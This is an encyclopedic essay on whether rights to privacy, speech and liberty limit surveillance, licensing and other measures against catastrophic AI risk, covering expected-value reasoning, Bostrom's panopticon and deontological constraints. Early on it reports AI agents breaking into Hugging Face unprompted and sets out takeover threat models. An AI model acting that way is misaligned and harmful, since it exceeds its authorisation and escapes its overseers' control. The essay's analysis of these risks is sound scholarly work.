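# Rights-based limits on the means of preventing catastrophic AI risk

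## The measures at issue and the expected-value case for them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI), through misuse or loss of human control, causes mass death or lasting collapse. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to reduce it. Some involve watching, licensing, silencing or vetting people who have done nothing wrong. Defenders of these measures usually point to the size of the disaster that might be averted. Critics answer that a large expected benefit is not enough to justify setting aside people's rights to privacy, speech and liberty.

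### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that someone sets out to do harm and AI makes the harm possible, or much larger. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give as examples the design of new biological weapons and large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On their account, loss of control happens when AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and disempower humanity, possibly to the point of extinction. A developer could cause this without meaning any harm, by training a system whose aims turn out to differ from the ones the developer intended.

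The difference between misuse and loss of control affects who bears the burden of prevention. A person planning a biological attack is hidden among millions of ordinary users, so a company or state trying to find them has to monitor many innocent people. With loss of control, there may be no guilty person to find, and restrictions fall on well-meaning engineers and scientists.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, began a series of public lectures in Toronto that November by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and people would be about as able to stop them as a private citizen would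 be to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Speaking in a personal capacity, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk over the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1%.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (October 2026). Both he and Christiano commented on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Christiano discussed the break-in in his first lecture and said recent months had brought roughly the signs one might expect shortly before something really bad,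 according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. LeCun blamed the break-in on leaky containment and poor oversight, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

A panel of experts surveyed in May and June gave estimates much closer to LeCun's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

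The estimates differ partly because they define the outcome differently. Christiano was estimating the chance of an AI takeover, which he thinks is reasonably likely, but not certain, to kill many people. The panel was estimating the chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus (2026) quotes and disputes that statement in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Estimates are much higher when smaller catastrophes count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, found that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

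Differences in definition don't explain the whole disagreement. If only half of all takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity, Christiano's figure would still imply a risk of about 5% in a single year, more than fifteen times what the panel gave for a period of over four years. The remaining disagreement is empirical. Christiano sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down, and he doubts that developers could keep control while it emerged. Marcus doubts a later step. He argues that even if machines had both the intelligence and the motive, someone would still have to show how that leads to the death of every human, and he says he has never seen this done with any sophistication. This is a good objection to forecasts of extinction, but a weaker one to forecasts of takeover. Harford (2026), in *The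 problem with P(doom)*, is suspicious of the whole exercise and suggests that people reach for a single number because there are too many real considerations to hold in mind.

### How the expected-value argument works

Expected value is the standard tool for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. It is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

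EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. A measure that cuts the chance by a tenth, to 0.9%, lowers expected deaths to 72 million, so it saves eight million lives in expectation. The measure will most likely save nobody, because the catastrophe probably wouldn't have happened anyway. But a one in a thousand chance of saving eight billion people has the same expected value as saving eight million people for certain.

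In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses practically the same calculation to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. Gowers was defending voluntary research, which restrains nobody, but the same arithmetic applies to intrusive measures.

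The loss of privacy looks small compared with the expected benefit. Eight million lives among eight billion people is one per thousand, so on this reckoning the measure is worthwhile if an average person would give up the privacy in question to avoid a one in a thousand chance of death. In money, at $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies have used to assess safety rules, eight million lives are worth $80 trillion, or $10,000 for every person on Earth. A defender of the measure can therefore accept that people care a good deal about privacy and still conclude that the benefit is greater. Including the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the benefit far larger.

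The conclusion also holds across a wide range of probability estimates. At the panel's 0.3%, the smallest event that meets its definition (800 million deaths) gives 2.4 million expected deaths, so cutting the risk by a tenth saves 240,000 lives in expectation. If a takeover kills everyone, which Christiano does not say, the same cut saves 80 million expected lives at his 10%, and 800 at odds of one in a million. Someone could reject the calculation on probability alone only by putting the risk at practically zero, as LeCun seems to.

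Two parts of the argument deserve more suspicion than the odds. The first is the figure of a tenth for how much the measure lowers the chance of catastrophe. The example stipulates this figure, and nobody has observed how much a given measure lowers the chance of an event that has never happened. The second is the premise that one ought to do whatever has the highest expected value. The arithmetic does not establish this premise, and a person can accept every number above and still reject it.

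### Rights, interferences and verdicts

A right here means a person's claim that places a duty on others. If Ana has a right to the privacy of her letters, other people have a duty not to open them. Courts enforce legal rights, while moral rights hold whether or not a court would enforce them. For example, the First Amendment to the US Constitution binds the government but not private companies, yet employees whom a company silences may still have a moral complaint.

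An interference is any act that limits a protected right, whether or not the limit turns out to be justified. If a fire crew breaks down a man's fence to reach a burning house next door, the crew interferes with his property, though hardly anyone would say it acted wrongly. He still had a right to the fence during the fire, which is why it seems natural that somebody should pay for it.

Philosophers distinguish a *pro tanto* reason, which carries some weight, from a verdict reached after weighing all the reasons. The neighbour's ownership of the fence is a *pro tanto* reason against breaking it, and the conclusion that the crew should break it anyway is a verdict. Showing that a measure involves reading private messages establishes an interference, and so a reason against the measure, but does not yet show that the measure is wrong. Nor can a defender conclude that a measure interferes with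 nobody's rights because it is justified.

In the expected-value argument, lost privacy is one harm to be weighed against others. Some philosophers hold instead that certain rights are constraints, which rule out an act even when it would produce more good overall, at least until the harm it would prevent passes some very high threshold.

### Seven kinds of measure

The broadest proposal is to watch everyone, as in the "high-tech panopticon" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described as a possible last defence against civilisation-ending technology. Most proposals are narrower and start from compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Software and data are easy to copy, whereas large clusters of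 chips are detectable, their owners can deny people access, their capacity is easy to measure, and only a few firms can make the chips. The policies they explore include creating an international chip registry, requiring cloud providers to report large training runs, and monitoring what customers run by methods meant to preserve privacy. The contributors disagree about which of these would be desirable.

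Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the capacity for a halt, go further. They list limits on sales of powerful home computers, bans on particular lines of research, and surveillance of researchers' computers. They also list records of where key researchers are and whom they work for, so that none can join a secret project unnoticed, and they rate this measure as technically ready.

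Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine two other proposals. The first is a licensing scheme modeled on US approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, under which a developer would have to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. The second would classify AI research, as the United States has classified nuclear research since the 1940s, so an official could forbid scientists to publish their own findings.

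Developers have adopted some measures without waiting for legislation, including scanning conversations for signs of misuse, keeping their methods secret and vetting their staff. Many also decline to publish their model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open model. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them.

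| Measure | Whom it watches or restrains | Right it touches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal surveillance | Everyone | Privacy, freedom of association | Proposal |
| Chip and cloud monitoring | Chip makers and sellers, data centres, cloud customers | Privacy, property | Part law, part proposal: US export controls on advanced chips are in force; the global registry and workload monitoring that Sastry and colleagues explore are proposals |
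| User monitoring | People who use AI services | Privacy, freedom of expression | Company practice |
| Licensing | Developers of the most capable models | Liberty to pursue one's work, due process, arguably speech | Proposal in the United States |
| Research secrecy | Researchers, and those who would read them | Freedom of speech, academic freedom | Company practice for trade secrets; the state classification scheme that Mark and Scher examine is a proposal |
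| Limits on open models | Developers who would publish weights, and people who would use them | Freedom of speech, freedom of inquiry | Company practice where a developer withholds its own weights; a general legal limit on release is a proposal in the United States |
| Staff vetting | Employees of AI companies, and applicants | Privacy, freedom of speech and association | Company practice; state tracking of key researchers, as in Barnett and colleagues, is a proposal |

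### Two complaints

Critics of these measures make two complaints, often together. One is that a measure will not work or will backfire, and the other is that it wrongs people even if it works.

Sastry and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that controls on compute will work. Better algorithms may let developers do more with fewer chips, some narrow but dangerous models need little compute, and people subject to controls have strong incentives to evade them. Worse, a control could backfire. Barnett and colleagues count the concentration of power among the dangers of advanced AI, and have in mind a regime that entrenches itself through unprecedented surveillance. A monitoring system built to prevent one disaster could help such a regime. The expected-value calculation can include all of these risks. If a measure lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point but raises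 the chance of an equally bad tyranny by the same amount, the added risk cancels the expected saving of eight million lives.

The complaint that a measure wrongs people does not fit so easily into an expected-value calculation. Suppose a system read every message sent to an AI model, caught every would-be attacker, never leaked a record and never fell into the wrong hands. There would be no reason to doubt that it works, but a user could still object that she had done nothing to warrant having her messages read. If every user had freely agreed to the monitoring but the system missed most attackers, she would no longer have that objection, but there would again be reason to doubt that the system works.

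Wording can obscure whether an objection is to a measure's side effects or to the measure itself. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy under "unintended consequences", next to leaks of commercial secrets, which is sensible for a harm that better design might reduce. Someone who thinks of privacy as a right would say that when a company reads people's messages to find the dangerous ones, the reading is how the measure works rather than a side effect.

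The two complaints also call for different answers. Trials, track records and better engineering are relevant to whether a measure works, but they settle very little about whether it wrongs anyone. That depends on who consented, what people owe one another for the sake of safety, and who carries the burden. The complaints are still connected, because a measure that achieves nothing has no benefit to weigh against the interference it causes.

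Barnett and colleagues grant that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. They argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all, so targeted oversight now could spare people worse intrusion later. Whether this answers the charge that the measures wrong people depends on whether respecting a right requires keeping total interference as low as possible or refraining from this interference, against this person, now.

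## Surveillance of everyone to stop civilization-ending technology

The idea of a high-tech panopticon comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper mostly about inventions that nobody has made yet. Bostrom asks what a society would need if some new technology let almost anyone destroy a city or kill billions. Part of his answer is the ability to watch everyone in real time. This would be suspicionless surveillance, which means watching people without individual grounds for thinking they are doing wrong.

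### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Once humanity draws a ball, it has no way of putting it back.

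The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

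The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

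The case for surveillance of everyone depends heavily on how many people no threat would deter. Bostrom thinks that for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterred by any threat. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, hardly any of whom could do enormous damage today.

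Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Controlling materials works for real nuclear weapons because the crucial ingredient is scarce, but it can't work for weapons made from glass and metal. The threat of punishment would stop most people,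 but not the few who would use such a weapon regardless of the consequences.

Bostrom guesses that if changing people's motives halved the number of willing attackers, the risk would fall by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a new technology would require before civilisation collapsed, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities span three to six powers of ten, that is 5% to 10% of the range.

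He also rejects halting all invention, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing especially dangerous research and speeding up protective research. Each of these measures would stop some threats, but he claims that none is a general solution, and that a general solution needs both policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to make every state take part.

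### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag's Orwellian name is deliberate. It uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and humans monitor the officers.

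Bostrom says that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. He offers the price as a hypothetical, not an estimate. Monitoring eight billion people at that price would cost $1.12 trillion, so the claim requires a world GDP above $112 trillion. At market exchange rates, world GDP was a little under $90 trillion in 2019, and monitoring that year's smaller population would have taken about 1.2% of it. GDP has since risen to roughly $120 trillion, so the claim is now about right. AI also dramatically reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026).

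At one point in the paper, Bostrom imagines a biological technology so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. A state that then refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He likens it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The remark applies only if such a technology exists, but in that case Bostrom does not accept the right to privacy as an excuse for refusing to monitor.

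His overall position is more guarded. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His analysis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He discusses the dangers of surveillance, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and majorities that leave unpopular people nowhere to hide, and says that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He suggests starting with narrower steps in biotechnology, such as background checks in certain laboratories and rules requiring suppliers to establish who their customers are. But these steps cover only some scenarios, he says, and fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only general protection.

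### A thousand false alarms for every plotter

To illustrate how many innocent people a mass surveillance system could accuse, suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, and that a detector catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Number of people | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 8,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Everyone else | about 8 billion | about 8 million | about 7.99 billion |

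Innocent people outnumber plotters by a million to one, so the detector raises about a thousand false alarms for every plotter it finds, and someone it flags has about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter. Bostrom also mentions a policy of jailing people on a suspicion of just over 1%. Even under that policy, the alarm alone would not be enough to jail someone, because the threshold is about ten times higher than 0.1%.

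The freedom officers sort the alarms. If they were as accurate as the detector and made their mistakes independently of it, they would clear all but about 8,000 of the innocent people and keep about 7,840 of the plotters, so roughly half of those still under suspicion would be guilty. This is a big improvement, but the officers would be looking at the same footage that the detector had misclassified, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes. Strangers would also have watched and listened to eight million innocent people. If the 0.1% is a daily rate, the average innocent person would trigger an alarm about once every three years.

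The same detector also misses too many plotters. It fails to flag 80, and the officers wrongly clear about 79 more. With easy nukes, that could mean about 159 ruined cities. If one attacker could kill billions, keeping the expected number of missed plotters below one would require catching more than 99.98% of them. Lowering the detector's threshold for suspicion would usually catch more plotters, but it would also flag more innocent people.

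### What the critics dispute

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is getting more vulnerable in the way "easy nukes" would suggest. He has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, and he cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend and didn't find one. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy, since people can imagine unlikely disasters that call for less governance as easily as ones that call for more. Bostrom chose to say little about the well-known drawbacks of stronger governance, and Hanson replies that someone looking for new advantages should look for new drawbacks too.

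The lack of a trend is good evidence against a gradual slide into danger, but weak evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understand enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a blaze that consumes everything in its path. (Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.) No data series on that planet would have shown the danger coming. But a hypothesis this hard to test is a weak basis for imposing something as drastic as the freedom tag. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but says it isn't at all clear that any benefit would justify such a regime.

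Other critics accept the danger but dispute the remedy. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment that could defeat a biological weapon. He therefore wants more people drawing from the urn at once, to raise the chance that an antidote arrives before the danger or along with it. This works in his model, but the effect can be small. If an urn holds 100 balls, one of them black and one its antidote, drawing one at a time gives a 50% chance of drawing the black ball before the antidote. Drawing two at a time lowers this to 49.5%, and drawing ten at a time to about 45%. Tabarrok also argues that faster progress shortens the wait for an antidote, but this helps only if an antidote exists, and Bostrom suspects there may be none for nuclear weapons.

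Tabarrok's more worrying point is that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. He argues that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. A world government determined to keep power would have reason to crush dissent, hold back progress and seek the most destructive weapons for itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) likewise lists AI surveillance among the factors that make a lasting global autocracy more likely. Bostrom anticipates this objection and replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that even some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. The two disagree about which risk is larger, and nobody has reliable estimates of either.

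The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that repression may create the people it is meant to stop. Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If so, more surveillance could produce more would-be destroyers, who would seem to justify still more surveillance. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation. The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the residual would raise the risk by only about as much as halving it would lower it.

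Surveillance would be useless against some disasters. *The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) considers the possibility that growing complexity makes societies so fragile that collapse becomes inevitable. A cascade of failures in power, food and finance may happen without anyone planning it, in which case surveillance would have no one to catch.

Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, starts from the best case, in which good people run a highly effective global surveillance system that the public has democratically approved. Even then, Brewer thinks, constant watching would discourage free thought and eccentricity. The situation is worse without these favourable assumptions, and Brewer concludes that universal surveillance is not a good idea as things stand.

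Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to how people reason about such proposals. They argue that the field of existential risk lacks a rigorous and safe method, a criticism Cremer introduced in a forum post, *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*. They treat Bostrom's paper as an example of thinking that an authoritarian state could exploit. His defenders reply that this ignores his hedges, and they are right about what the paper says. But he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, so it is fair to ask what a government might do with it.

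Nearly all of these objections are about consequences. Tabarrok grants that giving up liberty would be worth it if the panopticon guaranteed protection. Brewer comes closest to objecting on principle, arguing that imposing surveillance without democratic agreement would be bad in itself. None of these critics quite explains what complaint an innocent person could have if the system worked.

### What surveillance takes from people it never punishes

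Liberal thinkers have explained in several ways what a woman loses by wearing the tag for forty years, even if she never sets off an alarm.

One is control over what others know about her. The legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy in 1967 as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them reaches others. She may tell her sister about a miscarriage but not her employer. With the tag on, she can't tell her sister without the system picking it up too. Blurring and redaction reduce what the officers see, but she still doesn't control it. The claim has limits, since people have no right to stop their neighbours noticing when they leave the house, but any sensible limit would still protect a private conversation at home.

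Privacy also gives people room to dissent. They often try out an unpopular idea on a friend before defending it in public, and many drop the idea once they hear how it sounds. Bostrom concedes that people who think everything is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional", and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites research linking AI surveillance with self-censorship. Bostrom says his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. That limit might not protect dissenters, because in many past societies nearly everyone strongly opposed heresy.

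A third account concerns power. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on his goodwill. The woman is in a similar position if officials can look into any part of her life whenever they choose, even if they have never wanted to.

These accounts support different remedies. If the loss is one of control, the system should collect less. If it is a loss of room to dissent, people need places where they can be confident that nobody is listening. The objection to arbitrary power allows more surveillance, provided that courts, legislatures and the people being watched can effectively check those who run it. Nielsen hopes for something like this, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would come with very strong guarantees that it would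 suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as today's arrangements do. He has not yet said how to build such a system, but he is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious improvements to try.

### Keeping the system on standby

Bostrom suggests, as a compromise, building the surveillance system in advance but keeping its use far below its full extent until a civilization-ending technology appears. He reasons that a blogger might post instructions for mass destruction tomorrow, leaving hours or days to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

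Keeping the system on standby answers much of the complaint about control. If the cameras are off, nobody learns what the woman says to her sister. Standby does less to protect dissent, because she has to believe the cameras are off, and Bentham's prison relied on inmates not knowing whether they were being watched. The system could also hardly stay off completely, because the developers would need to test it on real people to make it reliable.

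Keeping surveillance on standby does little to satisfy republicans, who object to arbitrary power even when whoever holds it never interferes. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the authorities activate only by warrant and use scrupulously for years. Sanchez fears that the system would be hard to dismantle and too potent if the wrong people ever took control. Bostrom accepts that "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. As a safeguard, he proposes requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and releasing only the information that a decision-maker legitimately needs.

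A defender could add that states already keep dangerous powers on standby. The police can break down any door in the country, and few people think this alone makes everyone unfree. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to the mere existence of a power. But breaking down many doors takes many police officers, some of whom may refuse. AI does much of the work of surveillance, so fewer people are in a position to refuse. Bostrom's independent key-holders would have to replace that check, even during an emergency, when the pressure to agree would be greatest.

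### From lone bomb-makers to AI developers

The case for watching everyone depends on the danger being cheap, easy to hide and available to almost anyone. Training the most capable AI models is currently none of these. It takes large clusters of chips, which Sastry and colleagues describe as detectable, and only a few organisations can afford them. Inspectors can therefore monitor data centres without monitoring private homes. If there were 200 such sites and inspectors wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, they would raise a false alarm in about one round of inspections out of five, whereas the same error rate applied to eight billion people would produce about eight million false alarms per round.

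Bostrom puts an AI race in a different category from easy nukes. In a note, he describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to a less cautious rival. This problem comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would change those much. It might even make conflict between states worse. He recommends effective global governance for such cases. Watching the public would also not help if developers sincerely but wrongly believed their system was safe.

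The analogy fits misuse better. If an AI model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, the dangerous person would again be one among millions. Even then, there are narrower options than watching everyone, including intervening at the company that runs the model or at the suppliers of synthetic DNA. Bostrom would limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Intervening at the company isn't possible with an open model, since people can run it on their own machines.

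Cheaper training could also bring AI development closer to easy nukes. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a project that once took 100,000 chips would take about 100 after ten years, and a small group could hide those much more easily. Even then, anyone who fears losing control of AI would have reason to fear universal surveillance too. Tabarrok points out that the panopticon would need an AI system with access to most of what humanity sees and hears, connected to armed police.

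## How a right can forbid a measure that would do more good than harm

A critic who objects on grounds of rights can grant that a measure works and that its expected benefit is enormous. Her objection goes like this:

1. People have moral rights to privacy, speech and liberty.
2. The measure interferes with those rights in people who have neither agreed to it nor done anything to lose their protection.
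3. It is wrong to interfere with such rights merely because doing so would produce more good overall.
4. The only justification for the measure is that it would produce more good overall.
5. Therefore the measure is wrong.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the measure has to reject one of the premises. Few deny that the rights exist, but people disagree about what those rights cover. A right to privacy plainly covers a diary in a locked drawer, but much less clearly covers a company's rental of ten thousand chips. If it doesn't cover the rental, the argument doesn't apply to a rule that makes cloud providers report such customers.

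The second premise is true of only some of the people a measure affects. Someone who has clicked through an AI company's terms of service has agreed to monitoring, though only in a weak sense. A developer who trains a system that might kill other people is not a bystander, because she is imposing a risk on them that they haven't accepted. The argument therefore applies better to mass surveillance than to safety rules for developers.

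Philosophers have mostly debated the third premise, which treats rights as constraints. The fourth premise gets less attention and may be weaker. A defender of the measure can justify it without relying on the total amount of good, by arguing that it protects people who have a right to protection or that it requires innocent people to give only what they already owe.

### Respecting rights and minimising violations

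The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, people may pursue whatever goals they like, but only by means that respect other people's rights. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims for as few violations as possible. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is about to rampage through a town, and an official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. An official who wants to minimise violations would punish the man, because one wrongful punishment would prevent many murders, but one who treats the man's right as a side constraint would refuse, even though more violations would follow.

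Most people already accept that some of their duties forbid an act even when it would do more good than harm. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, gives the example of a parent who could neglect her own children to ensure that more children were lovingly cared for. She shouldn't do it, nor should someone break a promise just because this would lead other people to break fewer of theirs.

Barnett and colleagues argue for early controls on AI because targeted oversight now could spare people worse intrusion later. Their aim is to minimise intrusion. If a government reads Ana's letters today so that a future government will read fewer letters, Ana can accept the forecast and still object, because the government has no right to trade away her privacy for that result.

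If violating a right is so bad, it is puzzling that morality would forbid one violation that prevents five. Nozick, whom Waldron (2010) quotes in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, answers that people lead separate lives. A patient puts up with the dentist's drill because he himself will have less pain later. Nozick argues that a society cannot make the same kind of bargain, because "there is no social entity with a good that undergoes some sacrifice". A man punished to calm a mob gets none of the benefit from his punishment.

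This is a good reason to distrust talk of what is best for society as a whole, but it doesn't fully explain why the innocent man's claim should defeat the claims of the people the mob will kill, since each of them also has only one life. Defenders of constraints usually add that the official would be doing something to the man, while merely failing to stop what the mob does to the others. That seems persuasive when the mob will kill five people and much less so when it will kill five million. Nozick asks in a footnote whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He says he hopes largely to avoid the question, but anyone applying his theory to human extinction has to answer it.

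### Absolute constraints

Absolutists answer that no amount of good can justify violating a constraint. International law takes this approach to torture. Waldron points out that a state may suspend some human rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but may never suspend the ban on torture. He thinks lawmakers made some rights absolute because people are tempted to rethink them when they are frightened.

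The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a right is tested when respecting it directly reduces welfare. Absolute rights hold however large the loss. An absolutist must therefore let a catastrophe happen whenever violating a constraint is the only way to prevent it, and Cook, in a thesis on the subject, notes that some deontologists accept this. Hardly anyone would accept it for privacy, since an absolute right to privacy would forbid reading one email to save eight billion people. Absolutism is more plausible for torture, for killing the innocent, and perhaps for imprisoning them.

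Absolutists also have trouble with uncertainty. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006), a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is ordinary defence of others if he means to kill them, but the absolutist forbids it if he has no idea what he is about to do, because he is then innocent. Nobody knows which is true. An absolutist who forbids any act that might kill an innocent person must let the ten die even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the skier is innocent. By the same reasoning, an absolute ban on punishing the innocent would require closing every prison, because no court is completely certain of guilt.

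The absolutist could instead apply the constraint only if the skier's chance of being innocent is above some cut-off. Jackson and Smith argue that this leads to paradox. Suppose the cut-off is 5%, and two skiers on separate slopes each have a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person (1 − 0.96²), which is over the cut-off, so the theory seems to forbid shooting both.

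Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that the paradox disappears if constraints rest on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only that he may be innocent, and the chance of that is 4%. Neither can object on the basis of the 7.8% chance that at least one of them is innocent.

This reply also rescues criminal justice. If courts convict 100,000 people and are 99% sure of each, about 1,000 of the prisoners will be innocent. A rule against any serious chance of punishing someone innocent would condemn the system as a whole, but no single prisoner can complain that the court convicted him on weak evidence. (Tenenbaum develops a different approach in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, as an alternative to letting constraints depend on probabilities.)

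### Constraints that give way at a threshold

The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls himself a threshold deontologist, meaning he thinks constraints hold only until the harm averted passes some high level. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold*, Moore holds that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, once it would save enough people. On this view, averting something horrible counts for more than making people very well off, so it is unclear how much the loss of future generations who would never exist would count toward the threshold.

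Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Suppose the police may torture a bomber's innocent daughter to find the bomb only if it threatens at least a million people. If it threatens 999,999, they may not torture her, but if a tourist's arrival brings the number to a million, they may. It is hard to believe that one more person could make that difference.

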